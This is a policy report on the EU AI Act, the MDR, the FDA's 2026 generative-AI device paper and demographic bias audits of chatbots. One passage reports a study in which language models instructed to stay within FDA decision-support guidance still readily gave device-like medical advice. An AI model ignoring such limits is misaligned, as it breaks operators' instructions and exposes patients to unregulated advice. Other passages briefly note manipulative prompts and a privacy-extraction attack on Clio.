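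The postponement formally covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 10, 13 and 26. The rules on monitoring, incidents and planned changes are elsewhere in the Act, but in practice they are delayed too, because they apply to high-risk systems and the postponement includes the provision that classifies medical devices as high-risk. The legal ground for using sensitive data is already available so that companies can prepare.

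The 18-month period is shorter than the wait for the device rules, so a notified body that wants to assess imaging AI under the Act in August 2028 will need a designation under the Act by then. The amendments let it apply for designation under both laws through a single procedure, where device law provides one. If too few notified bodies are designated in time, companies could have trouble getting an assessment even if their products are ready.

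A company can also keep selling a model without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before 2 August 2028. If the design changes significantly after that date, the model must meet the full set of requirements, including an assessment.

This could discourage improvements. Suppose the company launches its detector in July 2028 and later learns that it misses more cases in older patients. Articles 10 and 13 do not apply if the company leaves the software alone, but if it makes a significant change by retraining the model to fix the problem, it has to comply with all the requirements. The MDR's surveillance duties would still apply and could force the company to act on a serious problem. But if the gap is moderate and nobody outside the company has measured it, leaving the software alone would be cheaper.

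### The proposal to move devices out of the main rules

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that the Act works alongside. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, including medical devices, in addition to the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

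In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B, as part of a wider revision of the MDR that aims to simplify the rules and make them less burdensome (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament tried to make the same move sooner through the amendments to the AI Act, but the compromise of May 2026 rejected it for medical devices and accepted it only for machinery.

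The machinery rules give some idea of how the move would work. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's substantive requirements into them. Lawmakers expect the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 to carry over to Section B products, including those to examine data for bias and disclose performance for specific groups. Articles 26, 72 and 73 are outside that range. If devices followed the same path, hospitals could lose their duty to monitor, and authorities could lose the separate reports on fundamental rights, unless the new device rules restored both.

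Device makers want the move because they see the present arrangement as double regulation. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer. Its maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check", and that one set of rules should cover the device because the risk to the patient comes from the device as a whole.

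The German association BVMed also prefers to build the AI requirements into the MDR, and it asked for an adjustment period of at least 24 months. The final law extended the deadline by only 12 months, to August 2028, although companies still have just over two years from the law's publication.

Opponents worry that patients would lose protections. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which the non-profit published while Parliament was considering the earlier attempt, warns that AI devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful high-risk duties. The German Medical Association (2026) wants the move to wait until replacement rules for AI devices are in force, because otherwise there could be a period in which neither set of requirements applied. It also wants rules on how hospitals and doctors deploy AI.

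MedTech Europe is right about some of the overlap, since both laws require quality management, surveillance after sale and technical documentation. But the AI Act already deals with much of this by letting makers combine their surveillance plans and by keeping ordinary injuries out of its incident reports. The amendments also let the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. That power is a better way to remove real duplication than a wholesale move.

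The duplication argument is weakest for differences between groups. The MDR does not require makers to examine data for bias or disclose accuracy for specific groups, so a maker that follows only the MDR has not already done that work. Auditors would lose little if these duties moved into the MDR word for word. Removing them first and replacing them later could mean they never apply to imaging AI, since devices might leave Section A before August 2028. The German Medical Association's amendment would prevent this and still give the industry its single set of rules.

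The revision is not yet law. In June 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the EU summarised the negotiations in a progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). According to Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*, ministers took note of the report and left the next stage to Ireland, which was about to take over the Council's presidency.

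Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, said the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from such checks, but the doctors and Health Action International share its concern. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, medical devices remain in Section A and the date of 2 August 2028 stands.

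### US and EU duties side by side

The US column below covers products with 510(k) clearance, and the MDR column covers classes IIa and IIb.

| | United States | EU: MDR, now | EU: AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results by group | Special controls require results for important cohorts, but do not require a breakdown by sex, age or race | No express duty | Accuracy for specific groups in the technical documentation, and "when appropriate" in the instructions |
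| Bias in data | Draft guidance only | No express duty | Makers must examine data for bias and act on it |
| Monitoring | No general duty to measure accuracy; the FDA can order a study | Surveillance plan, clinical follow-up and regular safety reports | Makers check continued compliance; hospitals monitor use |
| Incident reports | Usually within 30 days | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, plus significant trends | Only breaches of obligations protecting fundamental rights |
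| Changes | New 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised change control plan covers it | Maker informs the notified body of planned substantial changes | New assessment for a substantial modification; exemption for changes fixed in advance in systems that keep learning |

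## The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices

The duties in that table work best for software with a short list of possible answers. A pneumothorax detector either flags an X-ray or doesn't, so a tester can count each result as right or wrong. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to almost anything a user enters, and it may answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public.

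The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal. According to the FDA, it changes no policy, does not tell companies what evidence to submit, and leaves open whether existing law would allow its ideas. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that the ideas for testing before sale fit the agency's existing processes, but that monitoring after sale may need new legal powers. Binding rules are a long way off. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA also began its work on earlier AI devices with a discussion paper, in 2019, and published the main guidance years later.

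### Finished products, and the few on sale

The FDA wants to evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model inside it. Suppose a company sells a program that drafts chest X-ray reports for radiologists to check and sign. The company rents a general-purpose model from another developer and adds written instructions, past reports for the model to consult, and a filter for unsafe wording. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that these additions can change how a device performs, so good results for the rented model are unlikely to show that the finished program is competent. Such additions can also change performance gaps between demographic groups, as the study of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray models found.

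This focus limits the paper's scope. The developer of the rented model does not need clearance for the model itself, and the paper generally does not cover general-purpose chatbots with no declared medical use, even if people ask them about their X-rays.

The FDA has cleared few generative products. MedTech Dive reports that most of the AI devices the agency has authorised do not use generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that it did not appear to have authorised any that do. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one clearance, for a product from the company UpDoc on 23 December 2025. The product uses a language model for conversation, with an underlying fixed protocol and clinician supervision. The Congressional Research Service may have missed this clearance or not counted a product with a fixed protocol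 as generative. In March 2026 the FDA also gave a patient-facing program from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which can speed up review but does not permit sale.

Foundation models have also entered cleared devices, mainly in radiology, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*. Many of these devices are easier to test than the report-drafting program, whose reports can mention dozens of findings in any wording. A product that uses a foundation model to flag rib fractures, for example, still gives one answer about one finding, so the usual measures of sensitivity and specificity apply.

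### The risk grid

The FDA describes a possible grid for rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, although both functions only provide information. A program that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection would rank as less risky than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

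The X-ray program would move along the grid as its maker added functions:

| What the program does | Level of independence |
| --- | --- |
| Lists findings in a draft that a radiologist checks against the image | Gives information |
| Adds that the patient needs an urgent CT scan | Directs an action |
| Prepares an order for the scan, which a radiologist must approve | Acts under supervision |
| Sends the report and orders the scan without a radiologist | Acts alone |

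A missed pneumothorax can kill, so the possible harm is severe in every row.

The boundaries between rows are not sharp. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an output can direct an action without using words like "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. It also matters who reads the output. A radiologist can compare the draft with the image, but a general doctor on a night shift may not notice an omission, and a patient almost certainly would not.

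A device can therefore harm some groups of patients more than others even if its error rate is the same for all of them. If hospitals without a radiologist at night mostly serve rural patients, those patients will suffer more from the same mistakes. Giving the whole product a single position on the grid would not show this difference.

Covington says the grid leaves several questions open, including which functions count as medical devices, how the grid relates to device classes I to III, and how much evidence each part would require. So a company could place its product on the grid and still not know how many patients to include in its tests.

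### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA borrows its approach to testing before sale from the way doctors qualify. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every possible case, so they test a range of skills, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. The equivalents for a device are benchmarking, which means standardised tests outside patient care, and clinical confirmation under realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a company would choose among them according to its product's use and risk. The last column of the table applies them to the X-ray program.

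| Element | What it covers | Example for the X-ray program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising emergencies | Too little or too much alarm, false reassurance | Puts a large pneumothorax at the top of the draft |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift in long conversations, needless refusals | Declines a child's X-ray if its declared use covers only adults |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence, deferring to clinicians | Reports that an image is too blurred to read |
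| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, special populations | Suggests the follow-up that guidelines advise for a nodule |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions | Keeps looking after it finds one abnormality |
| Quantities and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Measures the width of the heart correctly |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, users' excessive trust | Uses wording that the referring doctor will not misread |
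| Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased or reordered inputs | Reports the same findings each time it reads an X-ray |
| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy levels | Misses no more disease in women than in men |
| Agentic skills, for devices that act in several steps | Planning, tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions | Asks before it orders a scan |

### Testing a report writer group by group

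The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices concentrates on sex, age, race and ethnicity. Dialect, accent and literacy matter more for generative devices because the user's language is part of the input. A patient who describes chest pain in dialect gives a chatbot different text from one who uses textbook terms, and may get a worse answer. The X-ray program's user is a radiologist. If a voice-controlled version misunderstood some accents, the errors could affect every patient of radiologists with those accents, whatever group the patients belonged to.

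Text input also makes a new test possible. The X-ray program reads the doctor's referral along with the image, so a tester can submit the same X-ray many times and change only the patient's stated sex or race. If the drafts consistently report different findings, the referral's wording caused the difference. The test is easy to run and needs no reference standard, but it cannot replace measured error rates, because a program that ignored the referral would pass and could still miss more disease on women's X-rays.

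To calculate error rates, the tester has to break each draft into separate claims and check them one by one. For 40 findings, two sexes and four age bands, there are 320 figures for sensitivity alone, many based on a handful of patients. An average score for report quality is easier to produce, but it could hide that the program misses one dangerous condition in one group.

Repeated runs can make the results look more precise than they are. Suppose the test set includes 100 women over 75 with a pneumothorax. The program mentions it in every draft for 80 of them, in none for 10, and in half the drafts for the other 10, so its sensitivity is 85%. The company generates ten drafts per X-ray, or 1,000 in all. The uncertainty in the sensitivity has two parts:

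Variance = (variance between patients + variance within patients / drafts per patient) / number of patients

The variance between patients is 0.80 × 1² + 0.10 × 0.5² − 0.85² = 0.1025. The variance within patients comes only from the 10 women whose drafts differ, and is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. With 10 drafts per X-ray, the variance of the average is (0.1025 + 0.025 / 10) / 100 = 0.00105, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6.4 percentage points. A single draft per X-ray would have given ±7.0 points. A company that treated the 1,000 drafts as independent would report ±2.2 points and could report a gap between groups that was due to chance. Repeated runs show how consistent the program is, but comparing groups precisely requires more patients.

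The FDA also suggests that whoever marks the drafts should be independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer, even if the marker is itself a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, welcomes automated marking because people could mark 1,000 reports to prepare the marking model instead of marking all 10,000. That would make larger subgroups practical. But small marking errors can badly distort measured accuracy, as in the study of the brain-bleed detector, and a marker that was less accurate for one group could create an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one. People should therefore check the marker separately for each group. The agency's scientists are developing automated methods for evaluating the conclusions of AI-written radiology reports, according to the FDA summary of a November 2024 advisory meeting.

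Published tests have other weaknesses. The answers may have been in a foundation model's training data, the test may have become too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones, or its patients may be unrepresentative. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could maintain secret test sets, which could be the paper's most useful idea for demographic audits. If every company had to run its product on the same hidden X-rays, with enough patients from each group, the results would be comparable across products, unlike those in today's 510(k) summaries.

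### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not hold in a busy hospital, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm them, listed here in order of increasing rigour and patient contact. It does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

| Form | For the X-ray program | Use for comparing groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | Run it on past X-rays from real patients | The company can collect many cases from each group |
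| Shadow deployment | Generate drafts for current patients without showing them to anyone treating the patients | Reflects the hospital's own patients, but small groups take years |
| Standardised patient interactions | Of little use, since the program does not talk to patients | For a chatbot, trained actors could vary their accent and vocabulary |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its drafts for real cases | Misses errors that the clinicians also make |
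| Prospective study | Follow patients whose radiologists use the drafts | Shows effects on care, but is usually too small for subgroups |

The least rigorous study design the FDA lists may be the best for finding a gap between groups, because it can include the most patients with the disease. The FDA concedes that some of these designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to prove a benefit in the usual way, and asks how companies should choose sample sizes.

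The choice of comparison also matters because an open-ended output often has no single right answer. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's suggestion of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians. Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no review. Suppose a clinic has no radiologist at night. Its doctors spot 60% of pneumothoraces in both men and women, while an AI program finds 90% in men and 75% in women. The program improves on the clinic's present care for both sexes, but it falls short of a panel that finds 95% in both, and by much more for women. The first comparison is a good reason to allow the program, since women would be worse off without it, but the second is a good reason to make its maker narrow the gap.

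### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for more monitoring. Less than five months earlier, it had refused Harrison.ai's petition to replace review with monitoring for some radiology products. The exchange would be more cautious than Harrison.ai's proposal because the agency would still review each device and could reject a weak monitoring plan.

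The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. In one, a company could repeat the original benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. This would show whether the software had become worse for a group in the test set. But the test patients stay the same, so it would not show whether a hospital's patients had changed.

Independent clinicians could also review samples of real inputs and outputs, but random samples contain few cases of disease. In the hospital example, 2% of X-rays showed a disease, 10% of patients belonged to the subgroup, and finding a ten-point gap required 64 diseased patients from that subgroup. A random sample would need 32,000 drafts to include that many, which would take more than 13 years at 200 drafts a month. If the reviewers took equal numbers from inside and outside the subgroup, they would need about 14,000 drafts. They would need only 280 if they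 looked only at patients whose later scans or treatment showed they had the disease, but hospitals would have to supply those diagnoses.

The remaining method is drift monitoring, which means checking for signs of declining performance linked to changes in patients, data or parts of the model. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though somebody would then have to evaluate those systems.

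Innolitics, which has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring can also catch failures nobody predicted. This argument is strong for software that changes often and can fail in unusual ways, but weaker for a performance gap between demographic groups that already exists at launch, which a premarket test could find.

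It is uncertain whether the FDA would make the exchange. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already lets post-market data fill some gaps in the evidence for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. The FDA's quality rules also require new checks when a company changes a design, but a generative device can get worse without a design change, so monitoring would need its own schedule.

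### When the supplier changes the model

The company that sells the X-ray program may know little about the model it rents. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could send the agency a confidential "master file", which device companies could cite in their applications with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to a capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe with the drug company but can show it to the FDA.

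According to Hall Render, the file could include the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures, results on healthcare benchmarks, subgroup performance and commitments about updates. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

Such a file could help reviewers find demographic gaps. If it showed that almost none of the model's training X-rays came from people over 80, a reviewer could ask the device company for a separate test on that age group. But hospitals and the public would not see the file, and the device company might not either. Developers also have little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers could use openness to attract device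 companies as customers, which seems plausible only if device companies make up enough of their business.

The file matters most when the model changes. If the developer replaces the rented model without notice, every draft may be different even though the company has not touched its own program. The FDA asks how companies should detect such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics proposes rerunning a standard test every night. That would catch a large failure quickly, but at the usual 5% significance level, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year for each group. The company would therefore need a stricter threshold and would miss smaller declines.

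Once the company knows about a change, it has to decide whether it may keep selling the program. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from keeping a record in the company's quality system to getting FDA authorisation first. A change control plan could cover some updates, but the company cannot describe changes its supplier has not yet decided on. It could instead specify the test that any new version must pass in each demographic group.

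The test would have to be larger than for ordinary software. In the earlier change-control example, two equally good versions disagreed on 6.5% of diseased patients, and the company needed 204 such patients per group. If drafts also vary by chance, as they did for the women over 75, the versions might disagree on another 5%. The requirement then rises to 361:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.115 / 0.05² = 361

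If the new version fails for older patients, the company cannot retrain it because the supplier owns the model. The company can adjust its instructions, change suppliers, withdraw the program or keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it. Suppliers would therefore help more by promising to keep old versions running until device companies had finished testing than by promising to announce updates. The FDA may have no direct power to require either promise, since foundation models "may not themselves be medical devices", according to an FDA advisory committee document.

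### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) draws on the views of device makers, foundation model developers and health systems. The Chamber supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not as a new classification system. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise companies could describe similar products differently or design them to fall just below a boundary.

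The Chamber also objects to assessing general "competency" and prefers to test the specific tasks a device performs. That would help subgroup audits, because a gap between groups on one task can disappear in a broad score. Its objection to treating products for patients as riskier by default is less convincing. The Chamber is right that a tool that collects points to raise at a later appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. But many patients cannot tell when a medical answer is wrong, and those who read less well or have no regular doctor are probably the least able to.

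In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This is true of benchmarks, which makers can run on their own computers, but only partly true of monitoring, because hospitals hold the later diagnoses that show which drafts were wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls more generally for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

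Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients and device companies also commented. They had already disagreed over the FDA's 2025 request for advice on measuring AI performance. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

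Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The X-ray program would raise that question only in its most independent form, in which it sends reports and orders scans without a radiologist.

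## Auditing a general-purpose chatbot across demographic groups

The program that drafts X-ray reports has a declared use, so a tester knows roughly what to measure. Suppose a company offers the public a general-purpose chatbot. Users ask it what salary to request for a new job, whether an employer owes them overtime, and whether they qualify for a government benefit. One user uploads a chest X-ray and asks what is wrong. The company declares no medical use, and its terms tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical decisions.

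People already ask chatbots about most of these subjects. In a survey described in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for personal finances and 12.7% for legal guidance.

### Why device law does not apply

In the United States and the EU, whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker claims. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* explains that a tool that gives disease-related advice is a medical device if its maker sells it with a specific claim of medical function. A general-purpose chatbot may answer the same question about an X-ray as a pneumothorax detector does, but it generally falls outside the rules if it is sold without such a claim.

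The chatbot's regulatory status depends more on how the company markets it than on what it can do. US medical device law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses images. If the company advertised the chatbot as a way to check X-rays, it would need FDA authorisation even if the software had not changed.

The company does not entirely control this boundary, because the US test of "objective intent" can cover a product's design and distribution as well as its label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says that chatbots can help consumers understand their health and gives scores on HealthBench, the company's own test of health answers. A regulator could cite statements like these as evidence of a medical purpose, though they are much weaker evidence than a claim to detect a collapsed lung.

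Instructions to the model do not reliably keep it within the rules either. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular language models to stay within the FDA's guidance on decision support. Both still readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but they also give better medical answers, so people have more reason to ask. On the version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's table does not break these scores down by patients' sex, age or race.

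### Finding out what people ask

A device maker declares what a device is for and tests it for that use, but a chatbot's developer has to find out after release what people use it for. Having staff read millions of private conversations would be intrusive and slow, so developers use language models to sort them.

Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed so that nobody has to read the raw conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out the main steps:

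1. A language model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model describes each remaining cluster, and another scores the description from 1 to 5 for privacy.

Tamkin and colleagues found that coding, writing and research were the most common uses of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They also compared languages and found that conversations in Japanese were more likely than others to be about elder care and ageing populations. With a similar system, the company in the example might discover that thousands of people upload scans and decide to test how well the chatbot reads them.

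The steps that protect privacy also remove much of what a demographic audit needs. The summaries leave out personal details, and the size limit removes small groups. If 40 people a month uploaded mammograms and asked about them in Portuguese, their cluster might never appear. The clusters also can't show what happened next, such as whether the man with the X-ray had a pneumothorax or the job applicant got the salary she asked for. Keeping more personal data would help the audit but make any leak worse, and *CLIOPATRA* describes a way to extract private information from Clio's output despite its current safeguards.

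In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of bias, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model to classify about 11.4 million opening messages from ChatGPT users. Only 30.1% fitted the 66 common tasks on their list, which ranged from writing a cover letter to identifying medical symptoms. A list of intended uses compiled from such data would miss most of what people do with the chatbot.

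Surveys can add some of the missing information about users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers over conversations and linked the results for heavy users of its voice feature to their answers in a pop-up survey. The company in the example could use a similar survey to ask volunteers for their age, sex and race, then ask them months later what a doctor had found. It would need to allow for possible differences between people who answer surveys and those who don't.

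Researchers outside the company can ask users to donate their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, linked to each donor's age, gender and country. A script removed names before the data left the donor's device. The researchers still chose not to publish the conversations, because a combination of a few life events can identify someone.

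### Swapping the name

An auditor who does not know users' demographics can send a chatbot the same question from "Ashley" and from "Brian" and compare the answers. Economists have long tested employers this way, using identical job applications under different names. Eloundou and colleagues applied the method to six OpenAI models on a large scale.

OpenAI researchers started with 1.1 million real English messages from paying ChatGPT users, with personal details removed. For each message, they generated answers to users with different names, two names per group. They used 30 names to compare men and women and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users of each sex. OpenAI's own GPT-4o model then graded the answers for quality and for harmful stereotypes.

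At first, when the grader was told which user had received which answer, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. The researchers therefore hid each user's group and asked the grader which answer a stereotype would assign to each group. They also showed it each pair of answers in both orders, to offset any bias towards the first.

Chatbots give varied answers even to the same user, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. To correct for this, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the pairs that ran against the stereotype from those that matched it. Suppose the chatbot recommends either nursing or medicine to everyone who asks for career advice:

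| Who is told to try nursing | Woman told nursing, man told medicine | Woman told medicine, man told nursing | Net rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of women, 50% of men | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 60% of women, 40% of men | 36% | 16% | 20 points |

In the top row, a quarter of all pairs match the stereotype although the user's name has no effect.

In a random sample of messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while rates for the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The final stages of training reduced the rates to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier level. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

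The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. The researchers asked people to rate some of the same pairs and compared their average ratings with GPT-4o's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for Asian and White users, 0.67 for Black and White users, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White users. The study found fewer racial than gender stereotypes overall, but some of that difference may be because GPT-4o was worse at recognising racial stereotypes. Graders from two other companies did not agree substantially better with people.

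Outsiders would find the study hard to repeat, partly because OpenAI could not share its users' messages. OpenAI did publish the hidden instructions that pass a user's written profile to the model, so outsiders can test names supplied in a profile. But they could not fully reproduce the memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats, and GPT-4o-mini's stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory. ChatGPT had a name from either source in only about 15% of chats, so the test also leaves out the many users whose identity shows only in what they write.

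### Work, law and money

OpenAI now includes a shorter version of this test in some of its system cards. The 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user gives a male or female name and makes a request, and GPT-4o grades the answers. OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use, because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic.

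A repeated test like this can show whether a known problem is getting better or worse. But the prompts were difficult for a model from 2024, and a new model may show bias on different prompts. Dividing by ten assumes that the relation between difficult and ordinary prompts has stayed the same. The card's description of the test also covers only men's and women's names, so it gives no result by race or age.

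A stereotype score can miss gender gaps in salary advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models about job candidates with identical qualifications and either male or female names. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594).

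The models also suggested different priorities for women and men, although no candidate had mentioned family or preferences. The odds that a model ranked remote or hybrid work as more important were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the figure for parental leave was similar. Men's lists gave more weight to company shares and help with relocation. A grader that saw one man's answer and one woman's might reasonably treat a $1,594 difference as normal variation. Born and colleagues could detect the difference because they averaged thousands of answers.

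An earlier study, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), had found the opposite gap. It used people's real conversations to signal who they were, without giving the model a name or label. The study added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose demographics were on record. The two models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, recommended slightly higher salaries for women than for men, and lower salaries for non-White users than for White users.

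Kearney and colleagues also asked about legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and medical symptoms. In some of these areas, the models answered more than half the questions differently for Black and White users, or for women and men. The researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary questions. People from different groups may also have discussed different topics in the earlier conversations, which could have affected the answers.

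### Medical advice

Audits of medical advice also produce different results. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient descriptions. All nine recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Another study, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested women had less need for pain medication.

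Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on acute pain and other pain cases and found no pattern of racial or sex bias. They varied the patient's race and sex, using either an explicit label or only a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent across groups to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

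The studies are compatible because they examined different decisions and different patients. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that found harmful changes in priority when patients were homeless or had a psychiatric history, but not when only their race, language or insurance changed. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed those harmful changes.

The largest differences that Young and Matthews found were between models. The same patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one model and 93% from another, though differences in how the researchers ran the models could explain some of that gap. If a company gives paying customers one model and everyone else another, poorer users could get worse advice as a group even if neither model treats anyone differently because of their name.

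### What a name or a dialect signals

A name is a weak signal of race, and it may also suggest class, age or religion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names with three other signals: an explicit label, an earlier conversation, and a question rewritten in African American English. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law.

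Conclusions about bias often depended on which signal was used. For race, eight of the nine combinations of model and subject had at least one pair of signals that clearly pointed in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time.

Models often fail to infer a user's race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names alone, depending on the list of names. A name-swapping test may therefore find no racial gap only because the model did not connect the name with a race. This is a good reason for caution about the low rates of racial stereotyping in OpenAI's 2024 study.

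Dialect changed the answers more, but it also changes the wording and formality of the question. This is a serious flaw for a researcher who wants to know whether a model reacts to race itself. The company in the example should care less about the cause, because if people who write in African American English get worse advice about overtime pay, they are worse off whether the model reacted to their race or to their grammar.

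### Chance, and models that notice the test

Many audits count how often a chatbot's answer changes when the name changes. This rate should be compared with how often the answer changes when the name stays the same. If the chatbot advises a user to see a doctor 90% of the time, two runs with the same name will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. An audit that swapped names and found that 18% of answers changed would therefore have no evidence that the name mattered. Real models vary this much on some questions. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns, and in 17.9% of those that tested its caution with controlled substances.

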